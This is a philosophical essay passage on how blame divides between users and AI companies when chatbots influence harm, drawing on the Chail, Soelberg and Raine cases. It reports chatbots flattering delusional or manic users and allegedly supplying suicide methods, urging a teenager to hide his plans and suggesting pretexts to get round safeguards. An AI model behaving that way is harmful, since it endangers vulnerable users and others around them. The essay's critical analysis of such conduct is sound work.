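Passing it isn't enough if Tomas was at fault for believing the chatbot. The jar carried a warning that he didn't read. On Rosen and Zimmerman's argument, he is to blame for missing it only if he had earlier done something he knew was wrong, such as skipping a label he knew he ought to read. Rosen adds that we can rarely be confident that this happened, because from outside it looks much like someone persuading himself that checking is unnecessary. We should therefore hesitate to blame Tomas and many other people.

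Rosen applies the same reasoning to ignorance of morality. An ancient slaveholder, in a society where everyone took slavery for granted, might not be to blame for failing to see that it was wrong. Elizabeth Harman disagrees, arguing that people who are wrong about morality can be to blame for their beliefs and the acts that follow, even if they handled the evidence carefully. If Harman is right, it matters a great deal whether a chatbot influenced someone's beliefs about the facts or about morality. A man who harms his neighbour might be partly excused if a chatbot told him that the neighbour was poisoning his dog, but not if it told him that revenge is noble.

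William FitzPatrick's reply is easier to apply. He argues that people can be to blame for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong, as long as they could reasonably have been expected to do better and failed because of faults such as laziness or arrogance. This seems right, and it doesn't imply that everyone who makes a mistake is to blame. A rested parent who had heard that some foods are dangerous for babies could be expected to read the label. We can expect less of Tomas after that week, and even less if the chatbot had assured him that he didn't need to check.

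Chatbots can supply a false belief and also discredit whoever might correct it. Ines believed that she could drive safely at any speed. If that had been true, the drive would have endangered nobody, so the belief can count in her favour. Her sister's message should have made her doubt it, and we would expect a well person to listen. But Ines was manic, and the app had responded to the message by suggesting that her sister was envious. Her ignorance was therefore much less her fault than if she had simply ignored her sister.

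### Impaired control and pressure

Influence can also weaken self-control, usually by worsening an already compromised state. Nine nights of excited conversation probably made Ines sleep less, which may have deepened her mania. The resulting loss of control excuses her to the same degree whatever caused it, assuming she didn't knowingly bring it on herself. Reducing her blame once because she was manic and again because the app had made her more manic would wrongly count the same loss of control twice. The app's contribution mainly affects what the companies are responsible for.

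Pressure excuses people when it makes it unreasonable to expect them to refuse. In English criminal law, duress is a defence to crimes committed under threat of death or serious injury, though not to murder. The defence depends on whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing relevant characteristics of the defendant, might have given in. A recognised psychiatric illness can count as a characteristic, but being unusually timid or easily led can't. The same compromise is sensible for moral judgement, because comparing people only with others exactly like them would excuse nearly everything.

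Few chatbots could put a user under this much pressure. Martin, who stayed at home because his companion app said his absence had hurt it, hardly needs an excuse for turning down an invitation. If the app had used the same guilt to get him to hit his brother, he would have no excuse, since almost anyone could be expected to refuse. Pressure might matter more for a 13-year-old who believes her only friend will leave her, but it would still reduce her blame for a cruel message far more than for an assault.

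### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon, and making threats to kill. For three weeks before Christmas, he had been talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the Replika app.

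Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out the order of events. Chail formed his plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. He applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and didn't join Replika until 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

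The chatbot did encourage Chail. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so, and when he asked three days before Christmas whether he could act earlier than planned, it reassured him. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered those words while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that what he was doing was wrong, and approached an officer. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan because of them. Anyone who treats the chatbot's encouragement as a cause of the attempt must therefore accept that its message about living also caused him to stop.

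Three psychiatrists gave evidence about Chail's state of mind. Dr Brown thought Chail was psychotic, and that loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Dr Hafferty thought illness had critically impaired Chail's judgement and self-control. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, found no psychosis and no reduction in responsibility, but thought the chatbot might have reinforced Chail's intentions.

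The judge, Hilliard, concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and possibly from September, and that his belief that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. But he held that Chail's responsibility was "still significant" because Chail had thought of the killing while he was well, had prepared for it in secret, and had never become incoherent. Hilliard took about a sixth off each sentence for mental disorder, lowering the starting figure for the threats to kill, for example, from 96 months to 80. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. After further reductions, mostly for the guilty pleas, the total was nine years, and Chail was to remain in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he had received the treatment he needed.

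Chail's false beliefs do little to excuse him. Even if he had been chosen to avenge a massacre, he would have had no right to kill a 95-year-old woman, and he wrote in his journal that trying to do so showed he was not a good person. The case that he was pressured is also weak, because he told Dr Brown that the angels, among whom he counted Sarai, had encouraged him but never told him to do it.

His best excuse is impaired control. His change of mind suggests he could still act on a moral reason, which weakens that excuse. However, he may have acted on that reason only because he thought it came from an angel, so we can't assume he would have listened to a friend or his own conscience.

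It is less clear why a plan Chail made while well should increase his blame for what he did while psychotic. Tracing bases blame for an act done without control on an earlier choice that led to the loss of control, so it doesn't apply here, because planning the attack didn't make him ill. The plan is better understood as evidence that his illness didn't supply the motive, and so explains less of the crime than it otherwise might. But many people have violent fantasies that they never act on, and psychosis and depression may explain why Chail acted on his. On that view, reducing his sentence by a sixth seems a small reduction, although a sentence also reflects the gravity of what someone intended and doesn't directly measure blame.

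### Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025) reports that the estate also sued Microsoft and alleges that GPT-4o's design allowed and sometimes amplified Soelberg's dangerous beliefs. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court later that month.

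Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the son's estate alleges ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Both complaints also suggest that some of his delusion predated his conversations with ChatGPT. The mother's estate describes ChatGPT as accepting "every seed" of his delusional thinking, and the son's estate says that he was more than ready to believe what he read.

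If the allegations are true, Soelberg has a stronger excuse than Chail, because he believed his mother was trying to kill him, while Chail wanted to avenge a massacre. People may use force to defend their lives but not to take revenge. Believing that his mother was spying on him would not have justified killing her, however, and even someone who fears for his life should leave the house if he safely can, though a man with psychosis may be unable to think of leaving. If ChatGPT assured Soelberg that he was sane, it also weakened the doubt that might have led him to question his other beliefs. Because he is dead, no criminal court will hear psychiatric evidence about him as one did about Chail, so his state of mind will have to be judged largely from the chat logs.

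On 13 April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the suit brought by the son's estate or pause it until the state case was over. This was a procedural ruling, and he made no finding about fault. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing is a separate question from whether it contributed to the suicide, and that a claim that a company failed to warn of a risk depends on which risk it knew about. A company might have ample evidence that its chatbot could deepen a user's despair and very little that it could lead a user to kill someone. It could then be more to blame for the suicide than for the killing.

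The Superior Court of California is handling the state suit together with others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling on fault in either Soelberg case since the April ruling.

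### The user's excuse and the company's blame

Even if Soelberg's delusion excused him completely, OpenAI would not necessarily be to blame. His excuse would depend on his state of mind, while the company's blame depends on what it knew, should have known and did. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If the company behind Tomas's chatbot had tested it thoroughly on questions about feeding babies, and the chatbot had given the wrong answer once in a million times, both Tomas and the company might have a good excuse.

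Courts also treat these as separate questions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which a woman alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Proof that the gunman was insane would not rebut that argument. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims over the Soelberg deaths and two other suicides to depend largely on causation. California's test is whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which it can be whether or not the user was sane.

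A company can be to blame even when the user is too. Iago is guilty however much Othello deserves blame for believing him. The court that sentenced Chail found him significantly responsible, but it didn't have to judge the company that ran Replika, and its finding doesn't clear that company. If the company's staff should have foreseen that the app would reassure a user who told it he planned an assassination, they were at fault for not preventing that reassurance, even though the plan was his.

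Ines's mania reduces her blame for the cyclist's injury whether or not anyone else knew about it. Her mania counts against the deployer only because of what she and the four families had disclosed. If she had kept her illness secret and the families had not written, her excuse would be just as good, but the case against the deployer would be much weaker. If she had been well and merely reckless, she would deserve far more blame, but the deployer would still be at fault for filing the families' four letters as product feedback.

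## Testing the argument that the user chose freely

The deployer of Ines's app could admit that its staff should have acted on the four letters and still deny that it is to blame for the crash. Nobody made her drive. She is 29, her sister had warned her, and she picked up the car keys herself. Companies can give some version of this answer in most cases of AI influence, and the argument behind it is a serious one:

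1. The result of a voluntary, informed choice belongs to the person who made it.
2. The user made a voluntary, informed choice.
3. So nobody else is to blame for the result.

The argument that the user chose freely applies most naturally to harm that people do to themselves. The cyclist never agreed to share a road with a manic driver, so Ines's choice can't weaken the cyclist's complaint. At most, her choice could mean that the cyclist should complain to her instead of the companies.

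### The case for leaving people to their choices

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. They may marry badly, climb dangerous mountains or refuse treatment that would save them. A person may find it insulting to be told that her decision was really somebody else's doing, and she may be right. Suppose that in a good year the app had encouraged Ines to leave a job she hated, and she had left and been happier. We would give her the credit, and it would be strange to treat her choices as her own only when they turn out well.

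Blaming companies for whatever a fragile user did after a conversation would also be bad for other users, because it would give companies a reason to treat everyone as fragile. They might refuse to discuss death, send a helpline number to anyone who mentioned a bad day, or close the accounts of people who disclosed a diagnosis. Severe vulnerability shows up in only a small share of conversations, so restricting all users would mostly affect people who didn't need it. And a person who confides only in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did, might confide in nobody if the chatbot refused to discuss their problems.

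These are strong objections to locking people out or overruling them, but much weaker objections to expecting an app to stop flattering someone who is ill, because that takes no choice away from her. Ines could have worked on her battery and driven to the city without the app telling her that she had never been sharper. The main complaint against the deployer is that its app encouraged her, and the deployer can't answer that by saying it had no right to stop her.

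### Whether the choice was the user's own

Tests of capacity assess what a person was able to understand and weigh, while theories of autonomy concern whether the motive behind a choice was really the person's own. Someone could meet one standard and not the other.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. He imagines two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it, so when he gives in, he takes the drug against his will. The other is glad to have the craving, and when he takes the drug he does what he wants in the fullest sense. Philosophers call this a hierarchical account because the higher desires determine which lower ones are the person's own.

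On Frankfurt's account, Ines's decision to drive was her own because she felt brilliant and had no wish to feel otherwise. That is hard to accept, since the mania produced both her confidence and her delight in it. Gary Watson raised the underlying problem in 1975 when he argued that a desire about a desire is still a desire, and that it isn't clear why it should have special authority over which desires are the person's own. Frankfurt's account does better with suicidal people who want to die and also wish that they didn't. It explains why a suicide attempt may not be fully their own act, even if they plan it carefully.

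In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman argues that a motive is someone's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. That reflection must be free of anything that would stop them from seeing the matter clearly, so Ines's opinion on the ninth night doesn't count. If she were well and learned that her confidence grew out of lost sleep, an untreated illness and nine days of praise from a model trained through people's ratings to please, she would probably disown it.

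But people also disown choices because they went badly, and the drive left Ines with a broken back. A fairer test is to ask her about something harmless from the same nine days, such as the hours she spent drawing batteries. If she disowns those hours too, the crash can't be her only reason for disowning the drive. Even then, her answer could reflect what doctors and relatives have told her since.

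Marina Oshana and Catriona Mackenzie defend relational accounts, on which autonomy depends partly on a person's dealings with others. Oshana argues that a man who sells himself into slavery isn't autonomous, however much he approves of his life, because someone else now controls it. Mackenzie's *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014) distinguishes having the freedom and opportunity to run one's life, having the skills to make choices that fit one's values, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. The last requires self-trust, which other people can support or destroy.

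Relational theorists have mostly worried about people who trust themselves too little, for example because a partner belittles them. A sycophantic app can instead make people trust themselves too much. The app made Ines trust her own judgement far more than she had grounds to, and the effect was much the same, because she stopped listening to anyone who might have corrected her.

Critics usually object that Oshana's view denies autonomy to many poor, isolated or oppressed people, which gives others an excuse to run their lives. A lonely man's decision to spend Sunday with an app may be fully autonomous. Relational accounts like hers are more useful for examining what a company did to a user's surroundings than for deciding whether the user's choices were autonomous.

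These theories lead to different conclusions about Ines, but the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg offers a way to proceed without choosing between them. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he points out that hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, so the sensible question is whether a choice was voluntary enough for the purpose at hand. The greater the risk, and the harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be before others have to respect it. Feinberg builds on Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, a passer-by may seize him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would let him go, while Feinberg would allow a delay to find out whether he is in his right mind.

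Feinberg was writing about when the state may interfere, but his reasoning extends easily to people already involved in a dangerous choice, who should not stand aside or help unless the choice is voluntary enough. A choice to die is irreversible, so it would have to meet the highest standard. Feinberg accepted that some such choices do, and he defended voluntary euthanasia. But a decision that someone makes at four in the morning, in an acute crisis, after weeks of little sleep, will rarely come close to meeting that standard.

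Feinberg's rule, under which the standard rises with the risk, is about how other people should treat a choice, and it would be a bad way to assign blame. So Ines's decision to drive may have been voluntary enough for her to bear some blame for the cyclist's injury, but not nearly voluntary enough for the deployer to rely on. When a company argues that its user chose freely, it may show only that the user deserves some blame.

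The choice also has to be informed, because consent covers only the risks a person understands. Ines knew she was talking to software, but she may not have known that the praise came partly from training on ratings, or that such praise can feed a manic episode. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT. Habib believes Mathias would never have used it if he had known there was a risk.

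### Whether a free choice clears everyone else

Even if Ines chose freely, others may also be to blame, because more than one person can be to blame for the same harm, as Iago and Othello both are for Desdemona's death. The deployer still needs a reason to think that Ines's choice removes its own responsibility.

The best-known reason comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). If someone drops a lit cigarette into dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames into a forest fire, we say that the smoker caused the fire. If instead the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, we say that the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré concluded that we don't normally trace a harm back past a free, deliberate and informed act to anyone's earlier conduct. Lawyers call such an act an intervening act. The principle concerns who should answer for a harm,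 so a company can't use it to show that its chatbot made no difference.

The principle protects companies less than it seems to. For Hart and Honoré, people don't act freely if they act under pressure, in ignorance or with an impaired mind. They also describe how someone can be responsible for another person's free act, either by inducing it with reasons, as advisers and blackmailers do, or by providing an opportunity they had a duty not to provide. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked, and an English court held him liable for the burglary that followed, although the burglar chose freely. An app that tells a user she has never been sharper, just after she says she will drive at night, is more like an adviser than like the careless smoker.

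The decision most helpful to companies is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque was an adult who had freely decided to inject a drug he knew about. But Lord Bingham, who gave the judgment, said the law makes exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable, not fully responsible, or acting under deception or mistake. Most of the users discussed here fit one of these descriptions. The ruling also left Kennedy guilty of supplying heroin, so Bosque's choice cleared Kennedy of the death without making the supply acceptable.

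*Commonwealth v. Carter* shows that words alone can make someone criminally responsible for another person's suicide. Conrad Roy was 18 and had attempted suicide before. His girlfriend Michelle Carter, who was 17, knew this and urged him for days to try again. In July 2014 he began an attempt in Massachusetts, became frightened and stopped. According to a message she later sent to a friend, she told him by phone to go on, and she did not call for help while he died. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, basing the verdict on what she did after he stopped. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, accepting that her pressure had overcome his will.

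Carter knew what she was urging, while usually nobody at an AI company reads the conversation, so the case is a poor guide to how much blame a company deserves. It is more useful for interpreting a chat log, because the judge looked for a moment when Roy hesitated and somebody's words persuaded him to continue. A log that contains such a moment is much stronger evidence against the claim that the user chose freely than one in which the user never wavers.

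*Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999) addresses the autonomy argument. Martin Lynch died by suicide in a London police cell in 1990. Officers knew that he might attempt it, although a doctor who saw him that day had found no mental disorder. The police admitted that they had been careless but argued that Lynch's deliberate act had caused his death. The House of Lords rejected this argument by a majority, because the police had a duty to take care to prevent that very act, and the duty would be worthless if the act excused every breach of it. The court nevertheless halved the damages because it thought Lynch shared responsibility for his death.

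That seems to be the right approach to moral judgement too, whether or not the damages should have been cut by half. If someone owes you protection against your own act, your choosing the act can reduce their blame but can't remove it. But police officers lock people up and take away their belongings, and their duty comes partly from that control. Reeves helps a user's family only if the company owed the user some similar protection, which the company could deny.

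In 1996, a machine at a car factory nearly killed Thomas Corr and cut off most of his ear. He became severely depressed and died by suicide almost six years later. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), his employer accepted that its carelessness had caused the depression but denied responsibility for the death. Lord Bingham answered that the suicide was not the informed decision of an adult of sound mind, since the depression had impaired Corr's judgement. The court held the employer liable and did not reduce the damages for Corr's part in his death.

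A company whose product made a user ill is in the same position as Corr's employer and can't use the resulting act as a defence. This is harder to say about a user who was already ill. Ines would have been manic even without the app. If its praise deepened the episode, the deployer can't argue that she acted freely to the extent that the app reduced her freedom, but it isn't responsible for the loss of freedom her illness had already caused.

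### Choices the user made earlier

The companies might give up the claim that Ines was free on the ninth night and say instead that she was free in the spring, when she stopped taking her tablets. They would be appealing to tracing, whose standard example is the drunk driver. By the time he hits someone he may be too drunk to steer, but we still blame him because he was sober when he drove to the bar.

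Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen where the earlier choice might lead. Manuel Vargas argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often couldn't. His best-known example is Jeff, a manager who dismisses employees callously, without thinking about it, because that is his character. He deliberately became that way at 15, after noticing that rude boys were popular. Most of us want to blame him, but no 15-year-old could foresee that being rude at school would make him cruel to employees decades later. Vargas concludes that either we blame far too many people or something other than tracing justifies blaming them.

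John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. Jeff at 15 couldn't foresee these employees or this office, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and Fischer and Tognazzini think that is enough to hold him responsible. They think we should accept that a person who couldn't foresee even that much isn't to blame for the later act.

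Their reply is right about Jeff, but any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Anyone who buys a car can foresee that it might hurt someone. A reasonable compromise is to blame people only if they could have foreseen the kind of harm that made their earlier choice a bad one. Drinking before driving is wrong because drunk drivers hit people, so a drunk driver can be to blame without having foreseen whom he would hit.

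Intoxication is the easiest case. Suppose a man knows that he gets violent when he drinks. He drinks heavily and complains about his flatmate to a chatbot, which replies that he has put up with too much. He then punches the flatmate. Under tracing, he is largely to blame because he could have foreseen a fight, even though he couldn't have foreseen the chatbot's reply. English law treats voluntary drunkenness similarly. In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords held that it is no defence to offences such as assault. The Court of Appeal limited this rule in *R v Hardie* (1985). Hardie took a woman's Valium after she told him that it would do him no harm, then set fire to a wardrobe. The court quashed his conviction because people take Valium to calm down, so a jury might have found that taking it was not reckless.

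With addiction, tracing has to go back further. If an alcoholic could barely resist the first drink of the evening, we have to look for an earlier choice, and perhaps one before that. We may end up with a teenager at a party who, like Jeff, could foresee very little of what would follow.

Stopping medication is different because patients are entitled to do it, and Ines had a real reason. Tracing requires an earlier choice that was wrong or unreasonably risky. If she made such a choice, it was probably stopping without telling her doctor or her sister, or without arranging for someone to take her keys if she became ill. Her past episodes then matter a great deal, because she could have foreseen driving recklessly if she had done so before, but had much less warning if she had only ever spent too much money.

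Sometimes the AI also influences the earlier choice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is true, tracing her death to her decision to reduce the medicine also traces it to the chatbot. Ines's decision can't be traced to the app in this way, because she had already stopped when she told it. Its congratulations may only have made her less likely to start again.

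Getting round a safeguard looks like the strongest evidence of a deliberate choice because it takes planning, but severely ill people can also plan. Suicidal people, for example, commonly hide their intentions from friends and doctors. The argument is stronger against a bored adult who gets round a safeguard to make a chatbot swear, and who then has little ground for complaint. It also matters whether the user saw the safeguard as protection. A man who believes that an update has imprisoned a conscious companion may think he is rescuing someone, and he can't foresee the harm to himself if he doesn't know that he needs the protection.

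Tracing also applies to the companies. The people who decided how to train the model and handle complaints were sober, rested and well when they made those choices, months before anyone got hurt. If foreseeing harm in broad terms is enough to blame Ines for stopping her tablets, it is also enough to blame the deployer for filing away the complaint letters. The deployer's lawyers can't reasonably argue that Ines should have foreseen a crash while claiming that nobody in the company could have.

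### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI's answer contains most of the arguments a company can make about a user's conduct.

The case over Adam's death is unresolved, and no court appears to have ruled on who was at fault. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups it with the suit over Suzanne Adams's death, and Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 such suits by 1 December 2026, as The San Francisco Focal reported. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to the strict rules of product liability, or a service, as the company maintains. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership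 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. That is fair, but one can still ask what each claim would show if true.

According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety. Late that autumn, he told it that knowing he could end his life calmed him, and it replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape. When he said that he was close only to the chatbot and his brother, it answered that his brother had met only the side of him that he chose to show. The complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so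 that someone would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one. Five days before he died, it allegedly offered to draft a note to his parents.

In their complaint, the parents also blame decisions by OpenAI. They say that in May 2024 the company dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and instructed it to keep such conversations going without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The parents attribute this rise to the February change, but he might have written more anyway as his condition worsened. By their own account, the chatbot was already discussing methods in January, so the February change can't explain how those discussions began. The May 2024 change might explain it, since it came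 before Adam started using ChatGPT regularly.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT caused it. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the company's fallback argument that, if anything could count as a cause, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The company cited terms that bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protections.

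If Adam broke those terms, that shows very little about blame. The age rule exists to protect children, so a child who breaks it doesn't lose his claim to protection. The ban on using ChatGPT for suicide prohibits behavior that is typical of people in a crisis. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the word "unforeseeable", because a company doesn't usually prohibit something it can't imagine anyone doing. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

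The claim that he got round the protections deserves more weight. OpenAI's lawyers say that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to avoid the chatbot's warnings, according to The Decoder. If he did, the company had less reason to suspect the truth in those exchanges, which would partly excuse the chatbot's replies in them. That excuse would be much weaker if ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext, as the *New York Times* reported in August 2025, and it wouldn't apply to replies to messages in which he was open about what he wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times, that the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. Because the disguise failed so often, it can't explain everything the chatbot wrote.

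OpenAI also relies on Adam's history. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says he told ChatGPT that for several years before he used it, he had had risk factors including recurring suicidal thoughts. If so, ChatGPT did not give him the idea, and it is more likely that he would have died without it. But the same history makes ChatGPT's replies harder to defend, because he was more vulnerable than most teenagers, and OpenAI knows about his history because he disclosed it to the chatbot. By this account he had also survived these thoughts for years, so his history doesn't show that he would have died that April.

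OpenAI's best point may be that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. If that is true, its safeguards often worked, and the family can't fairly say that OpenAI did nothing. How much this helps OpenAI depends on the rest of the log. Even if 100 referrals each answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, about three-quarters of those messages would have received no referral, although the two counts come from opposing sides and may not cover the same messages. The content of the other replies matters more than the proportion. A friend who gave Adam a helpline number a hundred times, but also advised him to hide his plans from his family, would have undone much of the good. A hundred referrals with no visible effect were also a sign that he needed something other than another referral.

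Finally, OpenAI says that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they had ignored him. If accurate, that might spread some blame to others, but it is the account of a distressed 16-year-old, and the people around him may not have recognised what he said as a request for help. The statement would also weaken the argument that he chose freely, because someone who keeps asking for help has not settled on dying. His alleged wish to be found and stopped would weaken it too. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint used selective portions of his chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update that December, it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. The full transcripts should show whether he wrote about wanting to be stopped,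 and what the chatbot replied.

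## Deciding what care was owed to vulnerable users

Even if a user's choice doesn't excuse a company, the company is to blame only if it failed to take the care it owed. The deployer of Ines's app presumably owed her more care than it owed a healthy user, because she had told the app about her bipolar disorder. How much more care it owed depends on what made her vulnerable and on what the deployer could have foreseen and prevented.

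### What makes someone vulnerable

Some theorists hold that everyone is vulnerable, because our bodies can break and we all need other people. Emory University's *Concepts for The Vulnerability and the Human Condition Initiative* describes vulnerability as "inherent and constant" from birth until death. This is a good reason not to divide users into the fragile and the normal, since anyone can lose a parent or go a week without sleep. But it gives a company no reason to treat one user differently from another. In *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, Mackenzie (2020) reports that critics consider the universal claim trivially true and think it obscures the particular causes that make some people more vulnerable than others.

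Another approach is to list vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report, which set out American principles for research on human subjects in 1979, named racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) presents the objections to such lists. The lists are too narrow because they tend to reduce vulnerability to being unable to consent, which leaves out a competent volunteer whose researcher has a conflict of interest. They are also too broad, because they grow until they include nearly everyone. Researchers also exclude listed people from studies "for their own good", so doctors know less about how to treat them.

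An AI company that barred everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would repeat these mistakes. It would turn away many people who are well and admit Shah and Morrin's patient, who had no diagnosis before his episode.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that we think of vulnerability in layers instead of labels. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts her example of a woman who becomes vulnerable by living in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, not simply by being a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate. People can gain and lose layers, and some layers cause others. Ines's layers include her disorder, stopping her medication, losing sleep and distrusting her sister. The app had no part in the first two, but it probably contributed to the last two.

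Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and is greater in young children and people with chronic illnesses. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as Martin's divorce. Some situational vulnerability is pathogenic, meaning that it results from an abusive or dysfunctional relationship, an injustice, or even a well-meant attempt to help. Mackenzie's example is a teenager who flees sexual abuse at home and becomes addicted to drugs in the shelter that was meant to protect her. If Martin's app makes him feel guilty for seeing his brother, he will see less of his brother and need the app more, and the app will be causing some of the loneliness it is supposed to relieve.

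In the University of Edinburgh's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers explains that identifying the source of a vulnerability can help establish who owes what. A company whose user is already ill has a duty not to make the illness worse. If its own product has made a user dependent, it must also remedy that dependence, and it cannot reasonably treat it as the user's private misfortune.

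### Why vulnerability creates duties

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that special duties arise because one person's interests depend on what another person does, rather than from a promise or an agreement, as people usually explain a doctor's duty to a patient. Parents have duties to a baby who has made no agreement with them, and someone alone on a beach has a duty to a swimmer in trouble without having promised anything. Goodin holds that the more our actions can affect a person's interests, the stronger our responsibility to protect them. He adds that we should try to eliminate "morally unacceptable vulnerabilities and dependencies". On this view, a company can't escape a duty to a suicidal user by saying that it only offered entertainment.

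One objection is that the principle implies too many duties. A billionaire's choices could affect the interests of millions of sick strangers, so the billionaire would seem to have duties to all of them. Goodin largely accepts that our duties extend further than we like to think, but many people will see such extensive duties as a reason to doubt the principle.

People can also make themselves depend on someone who never wanted it. Suppose a fan tells a singer he will harm himself unless she answers his letters. Perhaps she should alert somebody, but she doesn't owe him a correspondence. This is a good objection to Goodin's principle as a general theory, but it does little to defend a company that sells companionship. Mackenzie discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their possible ill will, and to let them judge how best to look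 after something you value. A company that advertises a friend who is always there invites this kind of trust.

According to Rogers and colleagues, the bioethicist Samia Hurst denies that vulnerability creates any duties of its own. She thinks it shows where people are most likely to suffer ordinary wrongs, such as breaches of confidence. She may well be right, but a company that owes every user reasonable care still has to do more for those whom its product can easily hurt. Similarly, drivers owe all pedestrians the same duty not to hit them, but they have to slow down outside a primary school to fulfil it.

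### Foreseeability and control

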